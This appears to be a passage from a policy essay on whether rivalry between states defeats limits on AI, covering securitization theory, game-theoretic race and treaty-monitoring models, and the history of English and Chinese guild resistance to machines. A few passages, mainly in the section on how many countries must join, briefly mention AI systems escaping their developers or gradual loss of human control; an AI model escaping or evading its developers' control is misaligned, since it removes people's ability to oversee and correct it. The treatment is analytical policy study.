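In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver argued that something becomes a security problem through a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. A representative of the state who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The state and its elites also decide how far that right extends, so they can always try to use it to gain control of an issue.

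Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. A securitizing actor, usually somebody in authority, declares that a referent object faces an existential threat. The referent object is whatever has an accepted claim to survive, which is often the state but can also be an industry, a national identity or a species. The actor asks an audience to accept measures that the normal rules wouldn't allow. Until the audience agrees, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

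In this framework an issue can be non-political, political or securitized. The state and the public mostly ignore non-political issues. Political issues are handled through ordinary policy, with debates, budgets and votes, while securitized issues are handled outside the ordinary rules. How an issue is classified may have little to do with how much harm it causes. Road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism, but since 2001 governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

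Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, which means returning an issue to ordinary politics. His slogan is "less security, more politics", and his main example is the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them a pretext for repression. In the 1970s West Germany's leaders accepted the existing order in the East in the hope of changing it later, because regimes with less to fear would have fewer excuses for repression. Wæver thinks this policy softened the regimes but didn't bring them down. The security claim failed in 1989 because the ruling elites had lost confidence in themselves and nobody wanted to be the one to demand order.

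### The claim that a rival will win

The sentence "we cannot regulate AI because a rival will win" has most of the parts that the theory describes.

| Part of the theory | In the claim about AI |
|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | A minister, a legislator or the head of an AI company |
| Referent object | The nation's security or independence |
| Threat | A rival state with better AI |
| Audience | The legislators who would vote on the rule, and sometimes the public |
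| Measure | Rejecting, delaying or cancelling the rule |

Whether the threat is existential depends on what the rival would win. The power to dictate terms to the country would qualify, but the theory doesn't apply to a warning about losing customers, which is an ordinary argument about jobs and profits. Speakers often don't specify what the rival would win, so an argument about market share can sound like one about survival.

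The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects statements from officials and companies that come close to the stronger version. In 2023, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. But in the same testimony he asked for a testing and auditing regime for powerful models. A speaker can therefore describe AI as a grave security matter and want more rules for that reason.

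The last row of the table fits the theory least well. A parliament that votes down an AI bill after an open debate is using its ordinary powers, so the vote isn't an exceptional measure under the 1998 definition, even if ministers repeatedly cited national survival. A president who used emergency powers to cancel local AI laws would meet the definition much better, as would a government that barred courts from hearing complaints about AI systems. The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025, but Congress never enacted, falls somewhere in between because it would have taken the decision away from 50 state legislatures, but through an ordinary statute.

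Some scholars would use a less demanding test for securitization. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, points out that many security policies aren't exceptional, and objects that scholars have set the test of success themselves. Under a looser test, a parliament that dropped an AI bill for security reasons would have securitized AI. But putting a defeated bill in the same category as a suspended constitution doesn't help much in deciding how worried to be. It seems better to call most such security claims securitizing moves that can end in competitive repeal. Voters may still lose something, because Abiri argues that the security frame turns a choice with several legitimate answers into a test of patriotism.

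### Objections to the theory

Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka's *'Securitization' Revisited* (2016), a review of two decades of research, finds that the audience is one of the least developed parts of securitization theory. The theory leaves unclear who has to agree, and whether they must accept the claimed threat, the proposed response or both. The review cites Paul Roe's study of the 2003 decision to invade Iraq. Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, and that was enough for Britain to join the invasion.

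Whether voters lose a decision about AI depends largely on who is persuaded by the security argument. Suppose most New Yorkers came to believe the school moratorium was helping China and elected a mayor who promised to end it. They would have made the decision themselves, even if the belief was false. If an AI company instead persuaded a few federal officials in private, and those officials threatened the city's funding, voters would have had no part in the decision.

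Didier Bigo and others, whom some scholars call the Paris School, think issues become security matters through the daily routines of police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, and through the databases they share, rather than through speeches. These professionals come to treat migration, terrorism and drug trafficking as one connected problem. Basaran's study of the zones where airports hold new arrivals found that exceptional treatment can also rest on ordinary laws. Delegation to AI could grow in the same way. A border agency might buy software that scores travellers, and the police might later borrow it to score suspects, without anyone declaring an emergency that voters could reject. If so, rules on what public bodies may buy would protect voters more than a change in political language would.

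McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, similarly objects that the theory covers only what dominant actors say, and only at the moment they intervene. Vuori, who defends the speech-act reading, replies that it makes people responsible for using the language of security. That is an advantage for voters, who can punish a senator for a speech more easily than they can punish an agency for its routine practices.

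The theory is also hard to prove wrong. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka find no clear boundary around what counts as securitization, and they note that researchers have mostly chosen successful cases. A supporter of the theory can say that the security frame worked if a parliament drops an AI bill, and that the securitizing move failed if the bill passes. A proper test might check whether bills that opponents attacked by invoking China failed more often than similar bills attacked by invoking cost. Even then, opponents might bring up China mainly when they already expected to win.

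### When the threat is real

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the fear of attack, object more simply that some threats exist whatever anyone says about them. Securitization theory takes no position on this, because it studies how a community comes to accept that something is a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Winston Churchill's warnings about German rearmament in the 1930s and John F. Kennedy's about a Soviet lead in missiles in 1960 were much the same kind of speech. Listeners could not have learned from analysing the words that Churchill was right about the danger and that Kennedy's "missile gap" actually favoured the United States.

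Rita Floyd tries to fill this hole in *The Morality of Security* (2019), which adapts the tradition of just war theory. She holds that starting a securitization is justified only if it meets five conditions:

1. An existential threat objectively exists.
2. The thing under threat deserves protection, because it serves basic human needs.
3. The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect it.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
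5. Securitization has a better chance of success than the less harmful alternatives.

Further conditions cover how governments carry out the measures and when they must stop. In a *Symposium introduction* to the book, Floyd explains that the moral question matters most for measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. Leaving AI unregulated would rarely be such a measure, but her conditions are still a useful check on anyone who justifies doing so by citing a rival.

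A general refusal to regulate AI would probably fail the fifth condition. A government that feared a rival's military AI could spend more on its own, or exempt military research from its rules, while keeping limits on hiring software and classroom chatbots. A rival's superior cyberweapons might meet the first condition by threatening a country's survival, but its automated bus depots would not. The third condition is awkward for AI companies, which may sincerely fear a rival state and also profit from the absence of rules.

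In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that a government has a duty to securitize only after it has tried less harmful options and they have failed. This is a stricter standard than the one she sets for when a government may securitize. On this account, a government that has never tried to regulate AI or negotiate about it couldn't claim that it has no choice.

### Studies of race talk in AI

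Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument about AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a conceptual paper without new data. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety, from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that such talk could crowd out discussion of what AI is for and help start the race it describes.

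Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) applies the Copenhagen framework to the Chinese government's language about AI. Zeng argues that the central government uses security language to mobilise local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its plans, and that this could undermine some of its aims. The government doesn't depend on votes, so it addresses this language mostly to people whose effort it needs. Security language also hasn't stopped China from regulating AI. Abiri reports that China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

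In the EU, security concerns have also been a reason to regulate. Daniel Mügge examines their growing role in European policy in *The Securitization of the EU's Digital Tech Regulation* (2023). In 2020, for example, EU governments agreed on common measures for 5G mobile networks that included restrictions on suppliers they considered high-risk. The effect of security language on restraint seems to depend on which danger people see, since they tend to want more rules when they fear a foreign product and fewer when they fear falling behind.

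Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), compares the rhetoric of a US-China AI race with the evidence about what China is doing. According to Abiri, the paper describes China's 2023 rules as quite heavy-handed and notes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. If so, American politicians who said that China would never restrain its own companies were wrong.

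These studies show that the language of rivalry is common, and give good reasons to think it matters. But they rely on close reading and argument, and none of them measures how many AI rules would have survived without that language.

### Abiri's three false promises

Abiri instead accepts that national security comes first and asks whether deregulation provides it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this belief rests on three false promises.

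The first is that speed brings a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which tracked scores on a site where users compare different models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but only 1.7% in February 2025, although American companies had about ten times as much computing power. Know-how spreads through openly released models and researchers who change jobs, and developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same performance.

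The best answer is that a follower can match the leader's old models and still be behind. If it matches each new model three months after release, the leader keeps a three-month lead. In late 2026 the best openly released Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American models. A lead of a few months could also matter much more if AI takes over the research that improves AI, because the leader might then pull away.

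The second promise is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri replies that good rules can help firms. Financial start-ups that tested products under the supervision of a British regulator raised about 15% more money. In the United States, the median time for reviewing a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. But the drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, so they don't show that review is quicker than no review. The six-month delay in the Baidu case is evidence that China regulates, but that is a long time in an industry where, by Abiri's own account, leads last only months. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, which suggests that the design of a rule matters a great deal.

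The third promise is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri argues that it weakens defences against AI-generated disinformation and cyberattacks, then makes biological weapons easier to obtain, and eventually encourages states to deploy systems that nobody can control. A defender of deregulation could answer that domestic rules don't bind foreign attackers, who can run an openly released model on their own computers. That answer is only partly convincing, because some of the rules Abiri wants would apply to the domestic platforms where the disinformation appears. It is stronger for the most advanced systems, because one country's careful testing may be little protection if a rival builds a system that it can't control.

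In simple terms, dropping a rule for the sake of security makes sense only if

months of lead gained × security value of each month > expected harm that the rule would have prevented

A licensing rule for the most advanced models might delay them by several months, and a reasonable person could worry about that. Most of the limits that voters and unions have won so far cause almost no such delay. For example, letting an algorithm discipline drivers in Toronto wouldn't give Canada's armed forces better AI any sooner.

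Wæver's theory helps explain a drawback of Abiri's strategy. Wæver thought people can't return an issue to ordinary politics by debating it in security terms. Arguing for regulation because it prevents bioweapons may persuade a defence committee to keep safety tests, but it doesn't help parents who want their children to learn from a teacher. Those parents need a debate in which national security isn't the only accepted reason for a rule.

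The phrase "mutually assured deregulation" also covers two different situations. In the first, all three promises are false, so a country that deregulates harms itself and should keep its rules whatever its rivals do. In the second, each country gains some security by moving faster than the other, but both would be safer if both slowed down. Each government could then fully understand Abiri's argument and still deregulate because it couldn't trust the other to hold back, an incentive that better language at home wouldn't remove.

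## The case that restraint needs agreement between states

Two governments that each drop their limits on AI out of distrust need some way to rely on each other. On the fourth view, countries can sustain limits on AI only if they adopt them together, because a country that restrains AI alone gives its rivals an advantage and will eventually give up. Members of the International Labour Organization have tried something similar for working conditions since 1919. Whether the argument holds for AI depends on what a government would do if it were sure its rival would hold back.

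### Two games

Two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would take advantage of the other's restraint. The numbers below show how much each government likes each outcome, with country A's score first. Defecting means refusing or abandoning restraint.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If B shows restraint, A gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by showing restraint. Promises don't help, because each state would do better by breaking them. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) points out that if the game is played only once, states that decide for themselves can't reach the better outcome.

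In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each government prefers restraint as long as the other restrains too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind:

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table gives the 2 to the country that restrains alone. That would make restraint the better choice whatever the other did, which contradicts their text, so the version above swaps the 2 and the 0.)

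Joint restraint is now stable, but so is joint defection, so each government's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will show restraint. If A thinks B will do so with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from defection. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

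That conclusion depends heavily on scoring being left behind as 0. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states see being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If being left behind scores −50 instead, A needs to be about 86% sure that B will hold back before doing so itself. A cautious government might then race even though it would much rather that nobody did.

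They chose the assurance game because they think even the winner of such a race would be in danger. Rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the system, and the few people who did control the system could overturn its democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar view. It describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and objects that people who make this case overrate the prize, underrate the risks and ignore how racing provokes others to race. For a reader who thinks the winner would probably keep control and gain enormously, the first table still applies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that Robert Jervis, the political scientist behind much of this literature, analysed rivalry between states as both kinds of game.

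Some company leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. This is only weak evidence about their preferences, since someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also want his rivals to stop and loses nothing by saying so.

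Limits with local aims, such as New York's moratorium, fit neither table. They can be worthwhile whatever other countries do, so a government doesn't need an agreement to keep them.

### Repeated play and slow detection

Cooperation can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each country restrains AI until it discovers that the other has defected, and then defects forever. Call the payoff from defecting alone *T*, from joint restraint *R* and from joint defection *P*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value a government puts on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. A defector receives *T* for *k* periods before the other country finds out.

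1. Restraint for ever is worth *R* ÷ (1 − δ).
2. Defection is worth [*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ] ÷ (1 − δ), which is *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on.
3. Restraint is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − (*T* − *P*)δᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs in the first table (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1), the right-hand side is 0.5. If detection takes one period, δ must be at least 0.5, so a government can care half as much about next year as about this one and still comply. If detection takes three periods, δ must be at least 0.79, and if it takes twelve, 0.94. If a government has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year and cares about nothing after that, its δ is at most 0.8, so at best it would narrowly meet the threshold for complying with an agreement whose breaches take three years to detect.

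The threat of permanent punishment is also less credible than the formula implies. After one country cheats, both would be better off resuming cooperation, and a government that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating. The formula also assumes that a country can't win the contest by cheating before anyone notices.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops that last assumption. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, but either can secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, both go back to racing. If not, the cheat keeps the lead it gains. To remove the incentive to cheat, the chance of timely discovery must be at least (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*), the same fraction as in the repeated game, which is 32% with Gan's payoffs. Fairly patchy monitoring can therefore be enough, though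 at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Chips keep accumulating during the pause, which shortens the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the paused leader from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have less time to detect cheating, so monitoring has to intensify until it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Agreements between closer rivals are harder to sustain, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but an agreement with a fixed inspection budget would weaken over time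 under a wide range of assumptions.

Gan's simulations give less support to the claim that restraint by one country is useless. The probability of a catastrophe is 80% when both countries race, 29% when only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% when both do. The follower gets most of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops. Agreement matters for longer pauses, because the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7%.

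Those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country has safely built AI that surpasses human experts. If the follower still has to build such AI safely itself, a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79%. A national rule that capped the leader's monthly risk without stopping development would raise the global risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader would be moving slowly just when its systems were most dangerous and the follower could catch up.

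### How racing erodes caution

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), is much simpler. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

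A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, then

probability of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*

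With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. The result supports the fourth view in a slightly unexpected way, since rivals would be safer if they feared each other's success less, even without an agreement.

The model's most quoted finding is that information increases the risk. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 1.5, the formulas give a 25% risk if neither team knows either team's capability, 50% if each knows only its own and 52% if each knows both. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

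Later work shows that rivals can be better off knowing more about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down. The model also assumes, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, that a disaster hurts every team equally. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop, and each can watch the other. If the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms stop at a definite point if they see each other's decisions immediately, but that both may continue until disaster is certain if news travels very slowly. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, which concerns knowing how strong a rival is rather than whether it has stopped. An agreement could let rivals see whether each has stopped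 while keeping some information about their strength secret.

The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is not a fanatic that will never stop. Low trust always leads to disaster, moderate trust may or may not, and high trust makes endless racing between two rational firms very unlikely. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire because each firm loses less by waiting and is tempted to let the other stop first.

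*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. At low risk the firms race, at intermediate risk both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk always racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think the results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments' beliefs about the danger could matter as much as the text of any treaty, and a government that thinks the risk is small would have no reason to want a treaty.

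*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe. If a disaster would hurt a country just as much when its rival causes it, the fear of disaster is no reason to let the rival go first. This reasoning is sound if the rival will go ahead regardless, but not if the rival would stop on seeing the country stop, as Fudenberg and Koh allow. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that pure self-interest can lead to a moratorium. Its variables include the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

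An experiment gives some support to the more hopeful models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, but players were more likely to switch to the safe option if their competitor had just chosen it. This support is limited because the players were people in a laboratory game, not governments, and the winners tended to have made more unsafe choices than the losers.

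In these models, restraint by one player usually helps a little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three competing labs that each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. If one lab cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%. This achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if it bound all three.

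### How many countries have to join

With more than two countries, a government also has to know whose defection would spoil the result. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort they depend on, and a review by the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) goes through the examples. Asteroid defense depends on the single best effort, because one country with a system for deflecting asteroids would protect everybody. Polio eradication depends on the weakest participant, because the disease disappears only if every country gets rid of it. The climate depends on total effort, so a country as small as Monaco can stay out of a climate treaty without doing any harm.

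Barrett puts agreements about what states ought not to do in a separate category, mutual restraint. The research group AI Impacts (2016), which applied the scheme to AI, gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example. Limits on AI belong there too, but agreements in this category differ in how much damage one defector does, depending on the harm they are meant to prevent.

Accidents with frontier AI are closest to the weakest-participant case. If two countries each run an independent 20% risk of causing a global disaster, the combined risk is 36%, and making one of them perfectly safe only lowers it to 20%. Unlike polio eradication, though, preventing these accidents involves only the few countries that can build such systems. Prevention also depends partly on the best effort, because one country could invent a safer way to train AI and share it with everyone.

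Preventing labour displacement depends on the total effort of all states. If a small country automates its call centres, the worldwide demand for human workers hardly changes, so an agreement among the largest economies would prevent most of the displacement. Each of them would still be tempted to take the others' customers, as in the first table.

Humans could lose control of AI if a single system escapes its developer, or gradually, in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. The risk of an escape depends on the least careful developer, as with other accidents. Preventing gradual loss of control depends on the combined effort of all countries, but powerful countries count for much more than weak ones because they put pressure on everyone else. Preventing either kind requires agreement among the most powerful countries, but not among all governments.

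Anomaly objects that Barrett counts as public goods things that only some people want, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. The same objection applies to AI. Almost every government would regard an accident that killed millions as a disaster, but a government with an ageing population may welcome machines that replace workers. Anomaly also thinks the treaty to protect the ozone layer succeeded partly because the banned chemicals had cheap substitutes, whereas fossil fuels did not. A firm that gives up an AI system for answering customers has to pay people to answer them, so limits on replacing workers look more like limits on fossil fuels.

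### Firms as players

Companies also take part in these games, and they can change what governments want. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold set this out in *AI regulation* (2025). Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government responds to evasion by tightening enforcement or tolerating it. Companies can also leave the market. When many countries play at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results. The last column adds what each would mean for a country with strict limits.

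| Outcome | When it is likely | Effect on a strict country's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling one product everywhere | They survive, with some evasion |
| International harmonisation | Conflicting rules become so costly that governments negotiate common ones | They become stronger or weaker, depending on the bargain |
| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | A large market regulates early and companies prefer a single version | They spread abroad |
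| Fragmentation | Governments treat AI as a matter of security or identity | They survive, but some products are dearer or missing |

Only harmonisation needs an agreement between states. Countries can keep national limits under the other three, so the framework counts against the strongest form of the fourth view, at least for rules about how people use AI within a country's borders. It gives less reason to think that national limits can protect a country from accidents that start elsewhere.

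Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with some cooperation between allies where it benefits them. They doubt that Europe's AI rules will spread as its rule on phone chargers did, when Apple switched to USB-C worldwide. Meta and Apple have instead delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe. These examples illustrate the argument but don't test it, and the framework doesn't assign a probability to any outcome.

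Agreement between states may also fail to produce restraint. Companies sometimes win over their regulators, as Lancieri and colleagues say technology firms did with Ireland's privacy regulator. The danger Lancieri and colleagues stress most is that companies will get the harmonised rules they want, and that those rules will be weak. A country with its own limits on AI might then have to give them up to comply with the agreement.

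## Whether rivalry defeated earlier resistance to machines

European craftsmen blocked labour-saving machines for centuries and then lost the power to do so, first in England, around the time of the Industrial Revolution. If competition between places caused this change, the history strongly supports the pessimistic view that local restraint only moves an activity elsewhere. In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018; journal version 2020) argue in detail that competition was the cause.

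Craft guilds each organised one trade in one city. The English guilds began largely as clubs for worship and mutual aid. Of 639 guilds with known rules, most of them founded before 1492, only 110 regulated their members' work. By the seventeenth century guilds were excluding outsiders from their trades. They fought almost every machine that saved labour, though they usually accepted inventions that saved capital or improved skills.

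### Two profit thresholds

The model has two identical cities. In each, skilled craftsmen use an artisanal technology to make goods such as cloth and furniture, while unskilled workers farm. Then a modern technology becomes available. It costs more to set up, but each worker produces more with it, and unskilled workers can operate it.

In a small market no firm sells enough to cover the set-up cost, so the craftsmen have nothing to fear and no reason to organise. The first threshold comes when the market is large enough for adoption to pay. Craftsmen then form a guild, which can stop every firm in its trade and city from adopting the machine unless the firms make up its members' lost earnings in full. The guild goes on blocking as long as

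profit from switching ÷ number of guild members ≤ craftsman's wage − unskilled wage

At the second threshold, profits are large enough to compensate everyone, and the guild disbands. Suppose 100 weavers earn £40 a year each and unskilled labourers earn £30. A weaver who loses his trade can find unskilled work, so he is £10 a year worse off, and the mill owners need £1,000 a year to compensate all 100. The guild blocks the machines if they make a yearly profit of £600, but if they make £1,200, the owners can pay the weavers and keep £200.

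Growth in a city's own population can take it past the first threshold but never past the second. Customers in the model spend a fixed share of their income on cloth, whatever its price, so the cloth industry in a city that doesn't trade takes in no more money after mechanising than before, when all of it went to the craftsmen. The industry has to hire more people because cheaper cloth sells in much larger quantities, and the same revenue can't pay them and compensate every weaver. Doubling the city's population doesn't solve this, because it doubles the number of weavers as well as the revenue.

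Firms that mechanise can take customers from a nearby city without having to compensate its weavers. The shorter the distance and the cheaper the transport, the more customers they can win. This result depends partly on the assumption that people spend a fixed share of their budget on cloth. If they spent more on cloth when it became cheaper, sales at home could fund some of the compensation, although Desmet and colleagues expect that competition would still matter more than size.

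In this model, competition ends resistance because a city that mechanises takes customers from its neighbour, and the extra income compensates the people who lose from mechanisation. This assumes that the neighbour still works by hand. If both cities mechanise, neither takes customers from the other, and there would presumably be less money for compensation. A government that hoped to use higher exports to compensate workers displaced by AI would have a similar problem, because countries can't all win customers from one another.

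The model also supports the case for coordination, because a guild that covered both cities would be in the same position as a guild in a city without trade and would never have to give way. Desmet and colleagues point out that workers later formed national and sometimes international trade unions, as one would expect if organisations grow to match the market they face.

### Evidence from England and China

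Desmet and colleagues support the model with evidence from the distances between English cities, the history of the guilds, case studies of particular machines, patent records and a comparison with China.

To find as many customers as it had residents, the average English city had to reach 93 km in 1400, 44 km in 1700 and 21 km in 1800. Much of the guilds' resistance to machines dates from the same centuries. The guilds offered little resistance when Parliament ended their privileges in 1835, which suggests that they had already lost most of their power.

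The case studies show most directly how competition weakened resistance to machines. Shearers in the west of England held back the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, for nearly two decades. In 1794 mill owners in Gloucester, where the shearers were less willing to use violence, began using it on rough cloth. The shearers of Wiltshire and Somerset eventually gave up because they were losing business to Gloucester. In 1604 the city government of Leiden, in the Netherlands, refused to ban a new ribbon loom because it feared the industry would move to Delft, where the guilds were weaker.

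The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, are a less clear case. Desmet and colleagues cite research that links the Luddites' turn against machines to an 1811 order cutting off trade with France, and the end of the violence to the order's removal in 1817. But wages and food prices also improved, and the government used force, with 12,000 troops according to an earlier VoxEU column by Desmet and Parente.

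The patent data cover 4,212 English patents from 1620 to 1823, although the statistical tests use only three twenty-year periods, around 1700, 1750 and 1800. Counties whose cities had more potential customers in other cities nearby produced more patents, even after the tests allowed for urban population and lasting differences between counties. Total market size, which includes a city's own residents, had either no clear relationship with patents or a slightly negative one. But patents record where somebody invented a machine, so they don't measure a guild's power to stop people from using it. A new canal or coalfield could also have attracted both townspeople and inventors to a county.

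China's cities were about as large as England's in 1700, but they were further apart. In 1893 the average distance from a Chinese city within which other cities' combined population matched its own was 53 km, still further than in England in 1700. By this measure, Desmet and colleagues put China close to two centuries behind England in competition between cities. Their two other measures imply lags of roughly 140 and 100 years. Chinese guilds were strong. When investors planned a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in the 1870s, the cloth guild resolved that nobody should buy machine-made cloth, and local officials withheld their support for fear of riots. The guilds declined in the early twentieth century, after railways and foreign trade had brought more competition.

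To test the timing, Desmet and colleagues fitted the model to England between 1400 and 1600 and then entered the later distances between cities. In the model, resistance ends when the average city reaches 2.8 times its size in 1400. England reached that point in about 1822, assuming its cities grew steadily between 1800 and 1850. If cities had stayed as far apart as they were in 1400, the average city would have needed more than 65,000 people for resistance to end, instead of about 32,000. Chinese cities in 1893 would still have had to be more than a fifth larger.

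The English date is impressive, but it wasn't forecast purely from earlier data. Desmet and colleagues took the cost of the modern technology from the profits of a mill between 1792 and 1812, and its productivity from wool-making in the 1780s and 1790s. The model also implies that Chinese guilds should have formed to block machines by the late seventeenth century, but most date from after 1850. Desmet and colleagues reply that China had few such machines to block until Britain forced it to open its ports in 1842. Either way, two countries are too few to rule out other explanations for why England industrialised first.

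The model's largest gap is that it leaves out courts, parliament and soldiers. Desmet and colleagues argue that the results would be much the same if large profits bought political influence instead of the guild's consent. That may be true of when the machines arrive, but it matters greatly to the craftsmen whether they are paid. English parishes supported the poor out of local taxes, which made it easier to live through the loss of a trade, but this support began before the main wave of machines and for other reasons. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, finds that winners have rarely compensated losers directly, because it is hard to identify the losers and measure what they lost. The evidence shows that resistance weakened where competition was strong, but it can't show how much of the change came from payment and how much from force.

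### Why British rulers sided with the machine owners

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, gives force a larger role. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* (2020), a review of his book *The Technology Trap*, summarises his explanation of why British governments backed the machines. For centuries European rulers had feared unrest more than they wanted new technology, so they usually sided with the guilds. In Britain, merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines gained influence in Parliament. Other members of the elite came to support them because they thought that restricting technology would weaken the country against its rivals. Parliament made the destruction of machinery punishable by death in 1769, and workers, who couldn't vote, had little means of stopping it.

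Frey adds an economic motive in McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, an interview about his 2025 book *How Progress Ends*. British wages were high, and the ruling classes worried that the country would lose export markets unless it mechanised. New roads also exposed each city's guilds to competition from elsewhere. This part of his account is closest to the guild model.

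Rivalry between states can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's neighbours faced it too. Francis I of Austria fought Napoleon's France repeatedly and lost, yet he blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology. *Technological Change and the International System* draws on the work of the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, who argues that governments favour new technology when threats from abroad outweigh the dangers at home. On that account, Francis feared his own subjects more than his foreign enemies. A modern democracy might weigh the two differently because, as Frey points out, workers who lose their jobs to machines can now vote.

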